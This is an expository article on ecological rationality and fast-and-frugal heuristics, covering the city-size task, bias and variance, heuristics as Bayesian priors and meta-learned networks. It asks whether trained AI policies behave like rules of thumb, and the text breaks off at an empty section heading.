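# Ecological Rationality and Fast-and-Frugal Heuristics as a Model of Learned Neural Policies

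## What makes a simple decision rule ecologically rational?

A heuristic is a decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. For example, a manager might remove customers from the active list after nine months without a purchase, regardless of what else is in their files. Since the 1990s, a group of psychologists has argued that such rules often work well because they suit the conditions in which people use them. They call this kind of success ecological rationality.

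Artificial neural networks, which underlie most of today's AI, also learn simple rules in training. An old worry about advanced AI is that a system will push some measurable objective as far as it can, at the expense of whatever the objective leaves out. Trained networks might be safer if they act on rules of thumb and do not maximize anything. The psychology of heuristics offers exact models of rules of thumb and a detailed account of when they succeed, though it cannot settle the safety question alone.

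### The two blades

The account starts with Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who wanted to replace the all-knowing decision maker of economic theory with one that a real mind could match. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) counted limits on computational capacity among the constraints that may enter the definition of rational choice. A person short of time can satisfice, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard without examining the rest. Simon later compared this idea to a pair of scissors whose blades are "the structure of task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor". Scissors need both blades to cut, so studying the mind alone cannot show why a way of deciding succeeds. *The Psychology of Thinking* illustrates the environment's contribution with an ant, a simple system whose behavior looks complicated over time largely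 because its surroundings are complicated.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complained that most researchers had kept only the cognitive blade of Simon's scissors. Their target was the heuristics and biases program, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s. That program compared people's judgments with the rules of logic and probability and traced the discrepancies to mental shortcuts. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues in the ABC Research Group opposed this approach in their 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. They wrote heuristics as step-by-step procedures that a computer can run, tested them against rival methods on real data, and asked in which environments each one succeeds. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recalls introducing the term "ecological rationality" because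 other camps were using Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" to mean either optimization under constraints or irrationality.

Part of the dispute was about experimental method. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), economists sympathetic to Gigerenzer's side, trace the more pessimistic verdict on human judgment to a change in method in *Ecological rationality and economics*. Early experiments let people learn a task from experience, while later ones described it to them in words. In one early study, which Gigerenzer describes, Tversky and his supervisor Ward Edwards gave each of 24 participants 1,000 trials to learn from. The difference between experience and description matters for any comparison with machines, because a rule must come to fit its environment through some process, such as evolution, teaching or practice.

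The deeper disagreement is over the standard of rationality. On the axiomatic view, people are rational if their preferences and beliefs obey rules of consistency. One of these is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out a mathematical result that gives the view much of its appeal. If a person's comparisons satisfy the axioms, we can assign every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always chooses as though maximizing expected utility, which is the technical sense in which an agent "maximizes something".

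Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, would limit that standard to what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, such as a lottery, in which one can list every possible future state and every consequence. In other situations, like planning a picnic, Gigerenzer judges a rule by how well it serves a goal, such as accurate prediction, compared with rival rules in the same environment. A rule that breaks an axiom may still do better than its rivals.

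In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found little evidence that inconsistency harms people. The standard argument for its danger is that others could drain an inconsistent person of money through a cycle of trades, but in more than 100 studies of intransitive choice they found no one who had lost money this way. However, few studies have looked for harm. Of the more than 1,000 articles they found on preference reversal, a related inconsistency, only four had tested for it, and Gigerenzer warns that this lack of evidence doesn't prove there is no harm. *Axiomatic and ecological rationality* takes a middle position, that both approaches are useful and each can accommodate insights from the other.

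### Choosing the larger of two cities

In the standard exercise of the ecological program, the task is to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who does not know the populations can infer the answer from cues, which are observable features used to judge something that cannot be observed directly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league.

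Cue validity is how often a cue points to the right option, among the cases where it separates the options. As a formula,

v = C / (C + W),

where C is the number of right answers the cue gives and W the number of wrong ones. Among all pairs in which one city has a top-league team and the other has none, the city with the team is the larger in 87 percent, so the validity of the soccer cue is 0.87. Pairs in which both cities have a team, or neither does, stay out of the count. A cue can therefore have perfect validity and be of almost no use. "Is it the national capital?" has a validity of 1.00, since Berlin is the largest city in the country, but it separates only 2 percent of the pairs.

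Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, divide every such heuristic into a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. Take-the-best searches the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that separates the options, and chooses the option that cue favors. If no cue separates them, it guesses. (The 1996 version begins with a step in which people who have heard of only one of the two cities choose that one.) Tallying does not stop early. It counts the cues that favor each option, weighting them equally, and chooses the option with the higher count. A weighted sum also adds up the cues, but first multiplies each by a weight, such as its validity.

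Tallying and weighted sums that use cue validities as weights are compensatory rules, because several weak cues can together outweigh a strong one. Take-the-best is noncompensatory, because once a cue separates the options, no later cue can change the decision.

Four of the nine cues are enough to make the rules disagree:

| Cue | Validity | Essen | Bremen | Leipzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once an exposition site | 0.91 | yes | no | yes |
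| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | no | yes | no |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes | no |
| Population | | 626,973 | 551,219 | 511,079 |

Suppose the task is to decide whether Essen or Bremen is the larger city. Take-the-best starts with the exposition cue, which favors Essen, and stops there. Tallying picks Bremen because three cues favor it and two favor Essen. The weighted sum also picks Bremen, which scores 0.87 + 0.78 + 0.77 = 2.42 against Essen's 0.91 + 0.78 = 1.69. Essen is larger, so only take-the-best, which uses the least information, gets the answer right.

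If Leipzig replaces Essen, the values on the four cues stay the same, so every rule must give the same answer as before, but this time take-the-best is wrong by about 40,000 people. A rule should be judged on its record over all 3,403 pairs, and in other environments too, because a single pair shows nothing about its quality. The result for tallying also depends on which cues are counted. With all nine, Essen beats Bremen by five to four.

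Compensatory and noncompensatory rules can make identical choices. Suppose the weights for the four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it. Essen now scores 10 and Bremen 7, and for any pair of cities this weighted sum will agree with take-the-best. Wang and colleagues report that Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved the general result, which gives a first precise example of what "fit" means. When the importance of cues falls off this steeply, a person who stops at the first separating cue loses nothing by ignoring the rest. In some environments, a rule that uses less information even predicts more accurately, which is called a less-is-more effect. When cues are close to each other in quality, a variant that waits for two cues to favor the same option tends to do better.

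The same result shows that someone following a rule of thumb can choose as if maximizing a utility function. For a fixed list of yes-or-no cues with known values, the score with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 is such a function for take-the-best. A person following take-the-best does not compute this score but makes the same choices as someone maximizing it. Gigerenzer writes that no utility function can represent lexicographic choice, the family of rules that includes take-the-best. That can be true when cues vary continuously, but not for a fixed list of yes-or-no cues. "Rule of thumb" describes how a decision is made, so an observer who sees only the decisions may be unable to tell whether someone used one.

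### Networks, training and policies

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into numbers, passes these through many layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step after each, and produces an output. Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. They run the network on examples, measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would shrink the error, and shift each weight slightly in that direction. They repeat this, often millions of times.

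The measure of success for a system that acts is usually a reward, which is a number that a program, a human rater or another network assigns to what the system did. Training then shifts the weights to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. A trained system's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. A chatbot's policy maps the conversation so far to the next piece of text, and a robot's might map camera images to arm movements.

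Training increases reward, but this does not imply that the resulting policy represents reward, aims at it, or maximizes anything else. Gradient descent keeps adjustments that raise the score on the training examples, and a set of rules of thumb may do that well. This is why comparing learned policies with human heuristics is worthwhile.

Those examples come from a training distribution, the range of situations the system meets in training and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. The city task shows how badly the same rule, correctly applied, can do after a shift. In Germany the state-capital cue has a validity of 0.77. Someone who used this cue alone in the United States would rank Albany above New York, Sacramento above Los Angeles and Springfield above Chicago.

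### When a trained policy counts as a heuristic

Gigerenzer and Goldstein grouped neural networks with multiple regression as rivals to the heuristics they proposed, because networks combine all the available information and let cues compensate for one another. Networks do consist largely of weighted sums, but a weighted sum with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 makes the same choices as take-the-best. The architecture therefore doesn't determine which kind of rule a network has learned. To find out, one has to examine the trained policy itself, and it should pass three tests before calling it a heuristic helps explain its behavior.

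The policy has to ignore information, meaning that its output does not depend on something that is available in the input and relevant to the task. Information the network never received does not count as ignored. The word "deliberately" in the definition has to be read more loosely for networks, because a psychologist who writes down take-the-best chooses what to leave out, while gradient descent produces weights that don't use the information without anyone choosing to exclude it.

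The rule also has to fit an identifiable environment. Working on the training data is too weak a standard, because nearly every trained policy meets it. Anyone who claims that a policy is ecologically rational must name the structure it exploits, such as a steep drop in the importance of successive cues, and say where that structure holds and where it does not.

Finally, the policy's success has to come from this fit. A policy might instead do well because it has memorized the answers, because it has worked out the full solution, or because almost any sensible rule does well on the task, which Wang and colleagues call a flat maximum. Comparing the policy with rival rules in the same environment helps to exclude a flat maximum. To test the other two explanations, an experimenter can alter the structure that the rule is thought to exploit and check whether performance drops where the account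 predicts.

Some of the original theory does not carry over to neural networks. Goldstein and Gigerenzer require that a heuristic build on evolved capacities such as memory and perception, which networks lack. But they also require that a model of a heuristic be able to explain poor reasoning as well as good, and this may be the most useful item on their list for AI safety, since a theory of learned rules that predicted only successes would be little help. The gaps in knowledge also differ. Psychologists can write out take-the-best in three lines, but Wang and colleagues concede that research has not got far in explaining how people come to use the right heuristic in the right place. Engineers know a network's learning procedure in full detail but often cannot say what rule it produced.

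### Stable moderation or brittle fit

Suppose that a trained policy passes the tests. There are then two ways to read its good behavior.

Heuristics might produce stable moderation, meaning behavior that stays within ordinary bounds after distribution shift and as capability grows. Someone who satisfices stops at the first option that is good enough and so never reaches the strange options at the far end of the list. If a network's policy consists of similarly limited rules, and nothing in it searches for the highest attainable score, it may keep behaving unremarkably in new situations, making only occasional, modest mistakes.

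The other reading is brittle fit, in which a policy's good behavior depends on regularities of the training distribution and changes when they do. The main support for this reading comes from the theory of ecological rationality itself. Gigerenzer says that people ought to rely on take-the-best over a linear model if certain conditions hold in the environment. Where those conditions fail, the recommendation no longer applies, and the theory does not predict how badly the rule will perform. A policy could therefore be fully ecologically rational and still behave as the German city rule did when applied to American cities.

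One can distinguish the readings by holding a policy fixed and changing its environment, or by comparing weaker and stronger systems that have had similar training. Both readings predict good performance in the original environment, and both allow errors under distribution shift, since even a moderate system makes them. The readings differ in the kind of error they predict. The city task reveals little about this because a rule that can only name one of two cities can, at worst, name the wrong one. The errors of a policy that writes and runs software, or moves money, are not limited in this way, so any moderation has to come from the policy itself or from the controls that people place around it.

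## When does ignoring information improve decisions?

Take-the-best, a rule that skips most of the evidence, can be more accurate than a standard statistical method that uses all of it. Its inventors had expected it to be slightly less accurate and useful only because it saves effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, recall asking audiences how the two would compare. Experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse, and nobody guessed that it would win.

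### A contest over 20 environments

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the best-known test in 1999. They collected 20 datasets, ten of them from a regression textbook, and turned each into a series of paired comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate or which of two houses sold for more. The statistical method was multiple regression, which finds the cue weights that give the smallest squared error on the cases used for learning. The contest also included tallying and a rule named Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. Each method learned from one part of a dataset and then made predictions about the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

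| Rule | Cues used, out of 7.7 | Correct on cases used for learning | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases it had learned from, but its accuracy fell nine points on new cases, while that of take-the-best fell four. Statisticians call this overfitting, which happens when a flexible method adjusts its weights to chance patterns in the sample that do not recur in new cases.

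The margins on new cases are small, though. Collins, in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, notes that take-the-best either beat or tied regression, depending on how the two are compared. The researchers had also split numerical cues at the median to make them yes or no, so that a house had either many bedrooms or few. This removed detail that regression could have used. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, later studied 51 datasets, including these 20. A linear rule chose correctly 79 percent of the time with the original numbers and 74 percent after the split.

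Regression is also a modest benchmark. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) compared take-the-best with stronger methods on the German cities: a three-layer neural network, two models that judge a city by its similarity to known cities, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Chater and colleagues saw no strong reason to prefer take-the-best.

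Henry Brighton found a flaw in this test in 2006. It scored each method on all the cities, including those the method had learned from, which rewards memorizing. When Brighton scored the methods only on unseen cities, take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size, and he found the same pattern in most of the other datasets. However, the neural network in the published comparison is a linear perceptron, which is close to an ordinary regression, and the environment contains only 83 cities, so the result is little evidence of how large networks that learn from millions of examples would perform.

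Brighton's most useful comparison changed only how take-the-best orders its cues. A "greedy" version accounts for overlap between cues by recalculating the validity of each remaining cue using only the pairs that earlier cues failed to separate. Although this version uses more information, its accuracy dropped to the level of the rival methods. In this environment, take-the-best was therefore more accurate than its rivals because it ignored the dependencies between cues.

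### Bias, variance and noise

A standard result in statistics explains how extra information can do harm. Suppose that the true relationship between the cues x and the outcome y is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A method learns a prediction function g from a random sample. Averaged over all the samples it might have received, its squared error on a new case is

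E[(y − g(x))²] = (E[g(x)] − f(x))² + E[(g(x) − E[g(x)])²] + σ².

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the method's average prediction is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the predictions vary from one sample to another. The last is the noise, which no method can remove. A flexible method usually has low bias because it can represent many relationships, but high variance because it also fits the random variation in each sample.

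A rule that ignores data can predict better than one that learns from them when the data are few or noisy, provided that its fixed assumption is roughly right. For example, a market stall takes 100 euros a day on average, with a standard deviation of 40. One forecaster predicts the average of the n days seen so far, which has no bias and a variance of 1,600/n. Another always predicts 110, which has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. The fixed forecast has the smaller expected squared error until n reaches 16, or 64 if the standard deviation doubles. A fixed forecast of 150 has a squared bias of 2,500 and does worse than the average from the first day.

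A rigid rule can predict better than a flexible one even when the flexible one can represent the true pattern exactly. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated daily temperatures that followed a cubic curve plus noise, then fitted curves of different complexity to samples of 30 days. A quadratic curve predicted better than a tenth-degree polynomial, even though only the latter can reproduce a cubic exactly.

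The formula holds exactly for squared error and only loosely for right-or-wrong choices like those in the city task, but the reasoning still applies. Nearly every rival method can reproduce any pattern of choices that take-the-best can make, so any advantage take-the-best has over them must come from lower variance rather than lower bias.

### Which environments favor which rule

Gigerenzer and Brighton cite conditions that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth identified in 1975. Tallying, which weights all cues equally, does well against regression when the cues together explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten objects per cue, and the cues are correlated. The first condition means the data are noisy, and the second means the sample is small. Correlation matters because it is hard to separate the effects of two cues that usually move together, so regression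 weights vary widely from sample to sample.

Dividing money equally among N funds is an extreme case of equal weighting, since it requires no past data. One study compared this rule with 14 optimizing models on seven investment problems. The models estimated their parameters from ten years of stock data, but equal division ranked first of the 15 methods on one performance measure, second on another and fifth on a third.

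Take-the-best suits environments in which importance falls steeply from one cue to the next. With three yes-or-no cues weighted 4, 2 and 1, or four weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1 as in the city example, take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum, as long as both rank the cues in the same order and treat the same value of each cue as favorable.

With weights of 4, 3 and 2, take-the-best and the weighted sum disagree when one option has only the first cue in its favor and the other has the remaining two. Take-the-best picks the first option, while the weighted sum picks the second by 5 to 4. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight profiles, and so 28 pairs of profiles, but the two rules disagree only on this pair.

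Cue validities can show whether steep weights are appropriate. If the cues are independent given the right answer, the ideal weight for a cue with validity v is the logarithm of its odds, ln(v/(1 − v)). Take-the-best is then optimal if each cue's weight exceeds the sum of all later weights. The German cities do not meet this condition, because the exposition cue, with a validity of 0.91, has a weight of 2.31, while the weights of the later soccer, train and state-capital cues add up to 4.38.

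Take-the-best still does well on the cities, partly because exact weights seldom matter. If one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one, it dominates the other, and any sensible rule chooses it. Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition. It requires only that, as favorable cues are counted in order of importance, one option's total never falls behind the other's and is ahead at some point. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006) studied this condition for yes-or-no attributes in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*.

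Şimşek illustrates it with coins. One pile holds 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and another holds 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, so there is no simple dominance. But the running counts are 6, 10 and 12 against 3, 8 and 9, and this is enough to know which pile is worth more, even for someone who knows only which coins are worth more than which. To see why, let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences between two options on three cues, and rewrite the weighted sum as

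w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = (w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃).

If the weights are positive and decreasing, every multiplier on the right is positive, so an option wins if its running totals never fall below zero and rise above it at least once. Take-the-best chooses the same option, because the first cue that separates the options must favor it. In the example with weights of 4, 3 and 2, cumulative dominance settles 27 of the 28 pairs, and the rules disagree on the remaining one.

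Şimşek measured how common these structures are. The averages over the 51 datasets, counting ties as dominance, were:

| | Yes-or-no cues | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance | 51% | 25% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 87% | 58% |
| Pairs on which the first separating cue agreed with the linear rule | 93% | 83% |
| Linear rules with noncompensatory weights | 17% | |

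In 32 of the datasets, fewer than 1 percent of the linear rules had noncompensatory weights, which are steep enough to guarantee agreement. Agreement is still very common, because less steep weights change the choice for few pairs of real objects. Reducing numbers to yes or no makes such pairs even rarer. The classic datasets were coded this way, which helps explain why simple rules do well on them.

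Şimşek's one-cue rule took the order and direction of its cues from the fitted linear rule, but a person or a machine would have to learn them. This may not take much experience, since Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) found in *Learning From Small Samples* that a few training examples are enough for substantial progress.

This explains why take-the-best loses little accuracy by stopping early, but not why it ever predicts better than another rule, since two rules that make the same choices are equally accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this by comparing take-the-best with its greedy version in two artificial environments. The greedy version predicted better when the cues were uncorrelated and their validities fell off in a noncompensatory pattern, the textbook case for take-the-best. Take-the-best predicted better when every cue was as strongly correlated with the outcome as possible, but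 some cues separated more pairs than others. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference between the two rules. A rule that matches the structure of its environment perfectly can therefore still predict worse than one that learns more reliably from the same sample.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Ordinary regression is easy to outperform when data are scarce because it starts with no expectations about the weights. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and revises it as data come in. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argue in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that heuristics succeed because they act like very strong priors, and that priors of moderate strength do better.

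Their proof for tallying begins with ridge regression, a common remedy for overfitting. It chooses the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²,

where the first term is the squared error on the sample and the second penalizes large weights. The penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, and the narrower the prior, the larger θ becomes. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the learner knows the direction of each cue, which cuts off the half of each bell curve with the wrong sign.

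As the prior narrows, all the weights shrink toward zero. A comparison depends only on their relative sizes, so dividing them all by the width of the prior doesn't change the result. In the limit, the data have no influence on these rescaled weights, and all have the same expected size, √(2/π), or about 0.8, which makes the model equivalent to tallying. As the prior widens, the model approaches ordinary regression with the signs of the weights fixed.

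Take-the-best needs a different prior, one that suppresses information about how cues overlap. The model makes a separate prediction of the outcome for each cue, and each prediction can use all the cues. The prior penalizes only the weights by which one cue influences another cue's prediction. When the penalty becomes infinite, each prediction depends on its own cue alone, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. Following the strongest prediction then gives take-the-best, and following the majority gives tallying. The prior therefore produces the weights of take-the-best, but deciding by a single cue comes from a rule that the researchers added to the model.

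Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 datasets of the original contest, and a prior of intermediate strength did best on every one. For the tallying model, this held at every training size they tried, from 10 to 115 pairs. Regression also did better than expected in these simulations. It beat tallying when the researchers supplied the cue directions, and less-is-more effects returned only when the methods had to learn the directions themselves. This suggests that regression does poorly with small samples partly because it gets the signs of some weights wrong. Larger samples also help. On house prices, regression predicted worse than take-the-best after 20 training pairs but better after 100.

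Discarding information is not the best policy for a learner that can use all of it and weight it suitably. This refutes the strong version of the less-is-more claim, in which Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if information and computation were free. Discarding information does more harm when data are plentiful, because the assumptions built into a heuristic don't change in response to evidence. Tallying would still weight all cues equally after a million examples had shown that one of them was useless.

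A rule that ignores information can still beat a rule that uses all of it badly, though this is a weaker claim. Bias can improve prediction, as both sides agree. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves cite ridge regression as a method that gains accuracy by accepting some bias.

The objection has limits too. The guarantee that more information never hurts assumes a correctly specified prior, which a real learner may not have. In the simulations, the best strength was the one that scored highest on the test cases, but a learner has to choose before seeing them. The argument also leaves out the effort of gathering cues, and take-the-best looks up about a third as many cues as regression.

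Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, offer a partial solution to the problem of choosing how strongly to regularize. They pull the regression weights toward those of tallying or take-the-best, whereas ridge regression pulls them toward zero. If the pull is too strong, the learner still ends up with a reasonable heuristic. In all 20 datasets, their method stayed accurate over a wide range of strengths, while ridge regression became less accurate at high ones. A prior made by shuffling regression weights among the cues gave no such protection, so the protection comes from the heuristic's rough fit with the environment, not from rigidity alone. For any learned policy, we can likewise ask which rules its training favors and whether they suit the environment. A later section examines one such bias, gradient descent's bias toward simple functions.

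### When the environment changes

The contests above split a single dataset at random, so a cue that was valid in the learning half was about equally valid in the test half. They measure robustness to noise, which is the ability to predict well from a small or noisy sample of an unchanged environment. A random split cannot test robustness to a change in the cues themselves.

Todd and Gigerenzer argue that important cues tend to stay important, while minor influences come and go. For example, April brings showers to northern places year after year, but May flowers depend on rainfall, temperature, seeds and pests, which vary. A heuristic that uses only the strongest cues should therefore still work when the environment changes moderately.

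The favorite example among advocates of fast-and-frugal heuristics is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were related to flu. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. After it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, Google expanded it to about 160 variables. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that it was predicting more than double the official share (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*). Google shut it down in 2015.

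*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a recency rule, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness will equal the most recent share published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google's model by 0.38. Katsikopoulos and colleagues give three reasons why the rule did better. Google's model had learned that flu comes in winter, so it failed when swine flu spread in summer. Its error also fluctuated more, and its first two versions became less accurate over time. Finally, media reports may have led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity, which would have made searches a poorer cue to illness.

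The rule's simplicity explains less of its success than this suggests. A regression on the same single number, with its two parameters re-estimated every week, did about equally well. With the official figures as first published, before revision, the average error was 0.27 points for the recency rule, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google's model. A rule that copies the figure from a year earlier is just as simple, but its error was 0.73. The recency rule succeeded because it used a recent official count, and because flu in one week predicts flu in the next well, even when the virus is new. This relationship held during the 2009 outbreak, although the seasonal pattern did not.

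Under what Katsikopoulos and colleagues call the unstable-world principle, simple heuristics tend to do well where the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, and complex algorithms tend to do well where conditions are stable, as in chess or face recognition. In a review they cite, economists forecast government spending, which is steady, better than simple rules did, but forecast interest rates, which are volatile, less well. They also cite the nine-month rule for inactive customers, which made fewer errors than a statistical model for an airline (23 versus 27 percent) and a clothing firm (17 versus 25 percent), and tied with it for an online CD retailer.

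These cases support the principle when the complex model depends on old data and the simple rule on a relationship that survives the change. They do not show that simplicity protects a rule whose own cue fails. Suppose that three independent cues separate every pair of options, with validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The strongest cue outweighs the other two by the log-odds test, so take-the-best is the best possible rule in this environment. Now let the validity of one cue fall to 0.4 while both rules stay as they are:

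| | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 90% correct | 87% correct |
| A weaker cue falls to 0.4 | 90% | 77% |
| The strongest cue falls to 0.4 | 40% | 66% |

Take-the-best loses no accuracy when a minor cue fails, as Todd and Gigerenzer would predict, but it does worse than guessing when its main cue fails. Tallying still gets most pairs right in that case because the other two cues can outvote the bad one. More training data from the original environment would not help take-the-best, since it already had the right order of cues for that environment. To restore its accuracy, someone has to check its answers in the new conditions and rank the cues again.

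## Do trained neural networks arrive at heuristics on their own?

Psychologists wrote take-the-best and tallying by hand. The case for treating learned policies as heuristics would be stronger if networks came to use such rules without anyone building them in. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) trained networks that learned to rely on a single cue in one environment and to weight cues equally in another, but the networks did so consistently only when training also penalized complexity.

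### Training over many tasks

Meta-learning trains a network on a long series of related tasks, rather than on a single one such as the German cities task, so that it gets better at learning new ones. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) give the example of a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 centimeters long, and wants to predict the length of the next one. Suppose that the mean lengths of insect species average 10 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 3, and that insects vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2. The best prediction is then about 13.8 centimeters, which is lower than the three insects' average of 14.3.

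A network that trains on many species can learn this correction. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it learns about a new species only through changes in its internal activity as the measurements come in. In theory, the best network of this kind makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference, and trained networks often come close.

Binz, Gershman and colleagues applied the method to paired comparisons. Each task consisted of ten comparisons between two options with four numerical cues, and the network received the right answer after each one. Every task had its own cue weights w, which a computer drew at random from a bell curve centered on zero. Option A was then the better one with probability

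P(A is better) = Φ(w·x / (√2 σ)),

where x lists the differences between the two options' cue values, w·x is their weighted sum, σ is the amount of noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a probability. With the noise they chose, an ideal learner would still get 15 percent of the tenth comparisons wrong.

The network was recurrent, which means that it carried an internal state from one comparison to the next. It estimated the four cue weights and its uncertainty about each, and a fixed formula turned these estimates into a prediction about the next pair. Training minimized

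E[−Σ log p(cₜ | xₜ, earlier comparisons, Θ)] + β · KL[q(Θ) ‖ p(Θ)].

The first term grows when the network gives the right answers cₜ a low probability. The second is the network's description length, roughly the number of bits needed to write down its connection weights Θ. Training learns a range of workable values, q(Θ), for each connection weight rather than one exact value. A wide range takes fewer bits than a narrow one, and a connection that could just as well be zero takes almost none. The constant β sets how heavily each bit counts relative to the first term.

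To identify the network's strategy, Binz and colleagues measured how unequal its estimated cue weights were. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes:

G(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ),

where d is the number of cues and minus signs on the weights are dropped. Four equal weights give 0, and a single nonzero weight gives 0.75, the maximum for four cues. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, which always agree with take-the-best on yes-or-no cues, give 0.38.

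### Three environments, three strategies

In one environment, the cues were ordered from most to least important, but a high value could count for or against an option. In another, high values always counted in an option's favor, but the cues were in no particular order. A third had neither regularity. The network received no description of its environment and had to learn any regularity from the training tasks.

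With β at 0.01, the network trained on ranked cues put nearly all the weight on the first cue. The network trained with known cue directions weighted the cues almost equally, which is tallying adapted to numerical cues. The network trained without ranking or directions estimated weights that ranged from nearly equal to very unequal, and its predictions were no closer to one heuristic than to the other.

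The one-cue strategy is simpler than take-the-best. Two options almost always differ on a numerical cue, so the first cue can decide nearly every pair. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to ignore cues, but not that it can learn to search them in order and stop.

### Why a capacity limit matters

When β is zero, the network is not penalized for complexity. This unpenalized network leaned toward one cue, or toward equal weights, early in a task, but later it often weighted several cues individually. In the environment with known directions, nothing distinguishes one cue from another before feedback, so the best estimate gives them all the same positive weight. Each answer then provides some information about which cues matter more. An unpenalized network learns to use this information, so it moves away from the heuristics. When β is high enough, the penalty for the connections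 needed to use the information outweighs the reduction in error.

Binz and colleagues conclude that adaptation to an environment is not enough to produce heuristics. A capacity limit is not enough either, since the same β produced no heuristic in the third environment. Both blades of Simon's scissors, the structure of the environment and the agent's limited capacity, are therefore necessary here. The finding is also consistent with Parpart and colleagues' argument against discarding information.

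The reason for using a heuristic here also differs from that in the contests with regression. In the ranked environment, the unpenalized network is more accurate, and training with a penalty gives up some accuracy for a shorter description. This is the older idea that heuristics trade accuracy for effort.

A heuristic can also persist when an agent's choices no longer show it. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent from two recurrent networks of the same size with the same inputs. One network produces a default policy π₀, and the other produces the policy π that the agent follows. Training maximizes

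E[reward] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)],

where L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy and L(π | π₀) measures how far the agent's actual policy departs from it. On the ranked comparison task, the agent decided by one cue. When the researchers made departures cheaper, its choices became compensatory, but the default policy still relied on one cue.

The same agent also learned to navigate to whichever of two goals a signal indicated. One goal came up more often in training, and when Moskovitz and colleagues disabled the second network, the agent ignored the signal and always went to that goal. The intact agent's behavior did not reveal this habit. However, the design sets aside the default network for such habits by always penalizing its complexity, and most networks have no such separate part.

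Other pressures may produce heuristics. Binz and colleagues cite a model that penalizes computing time and also arrives at take-the-best. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives a rule with the same structure from uncertainty about how reliable the cues are. Its agent checks cues in order of validity and stops early when this uncertainty is high. The result is a theorem about an idealized agent, so it does not show that gradient descent would find the rule.

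### Do people choose the same strategies?

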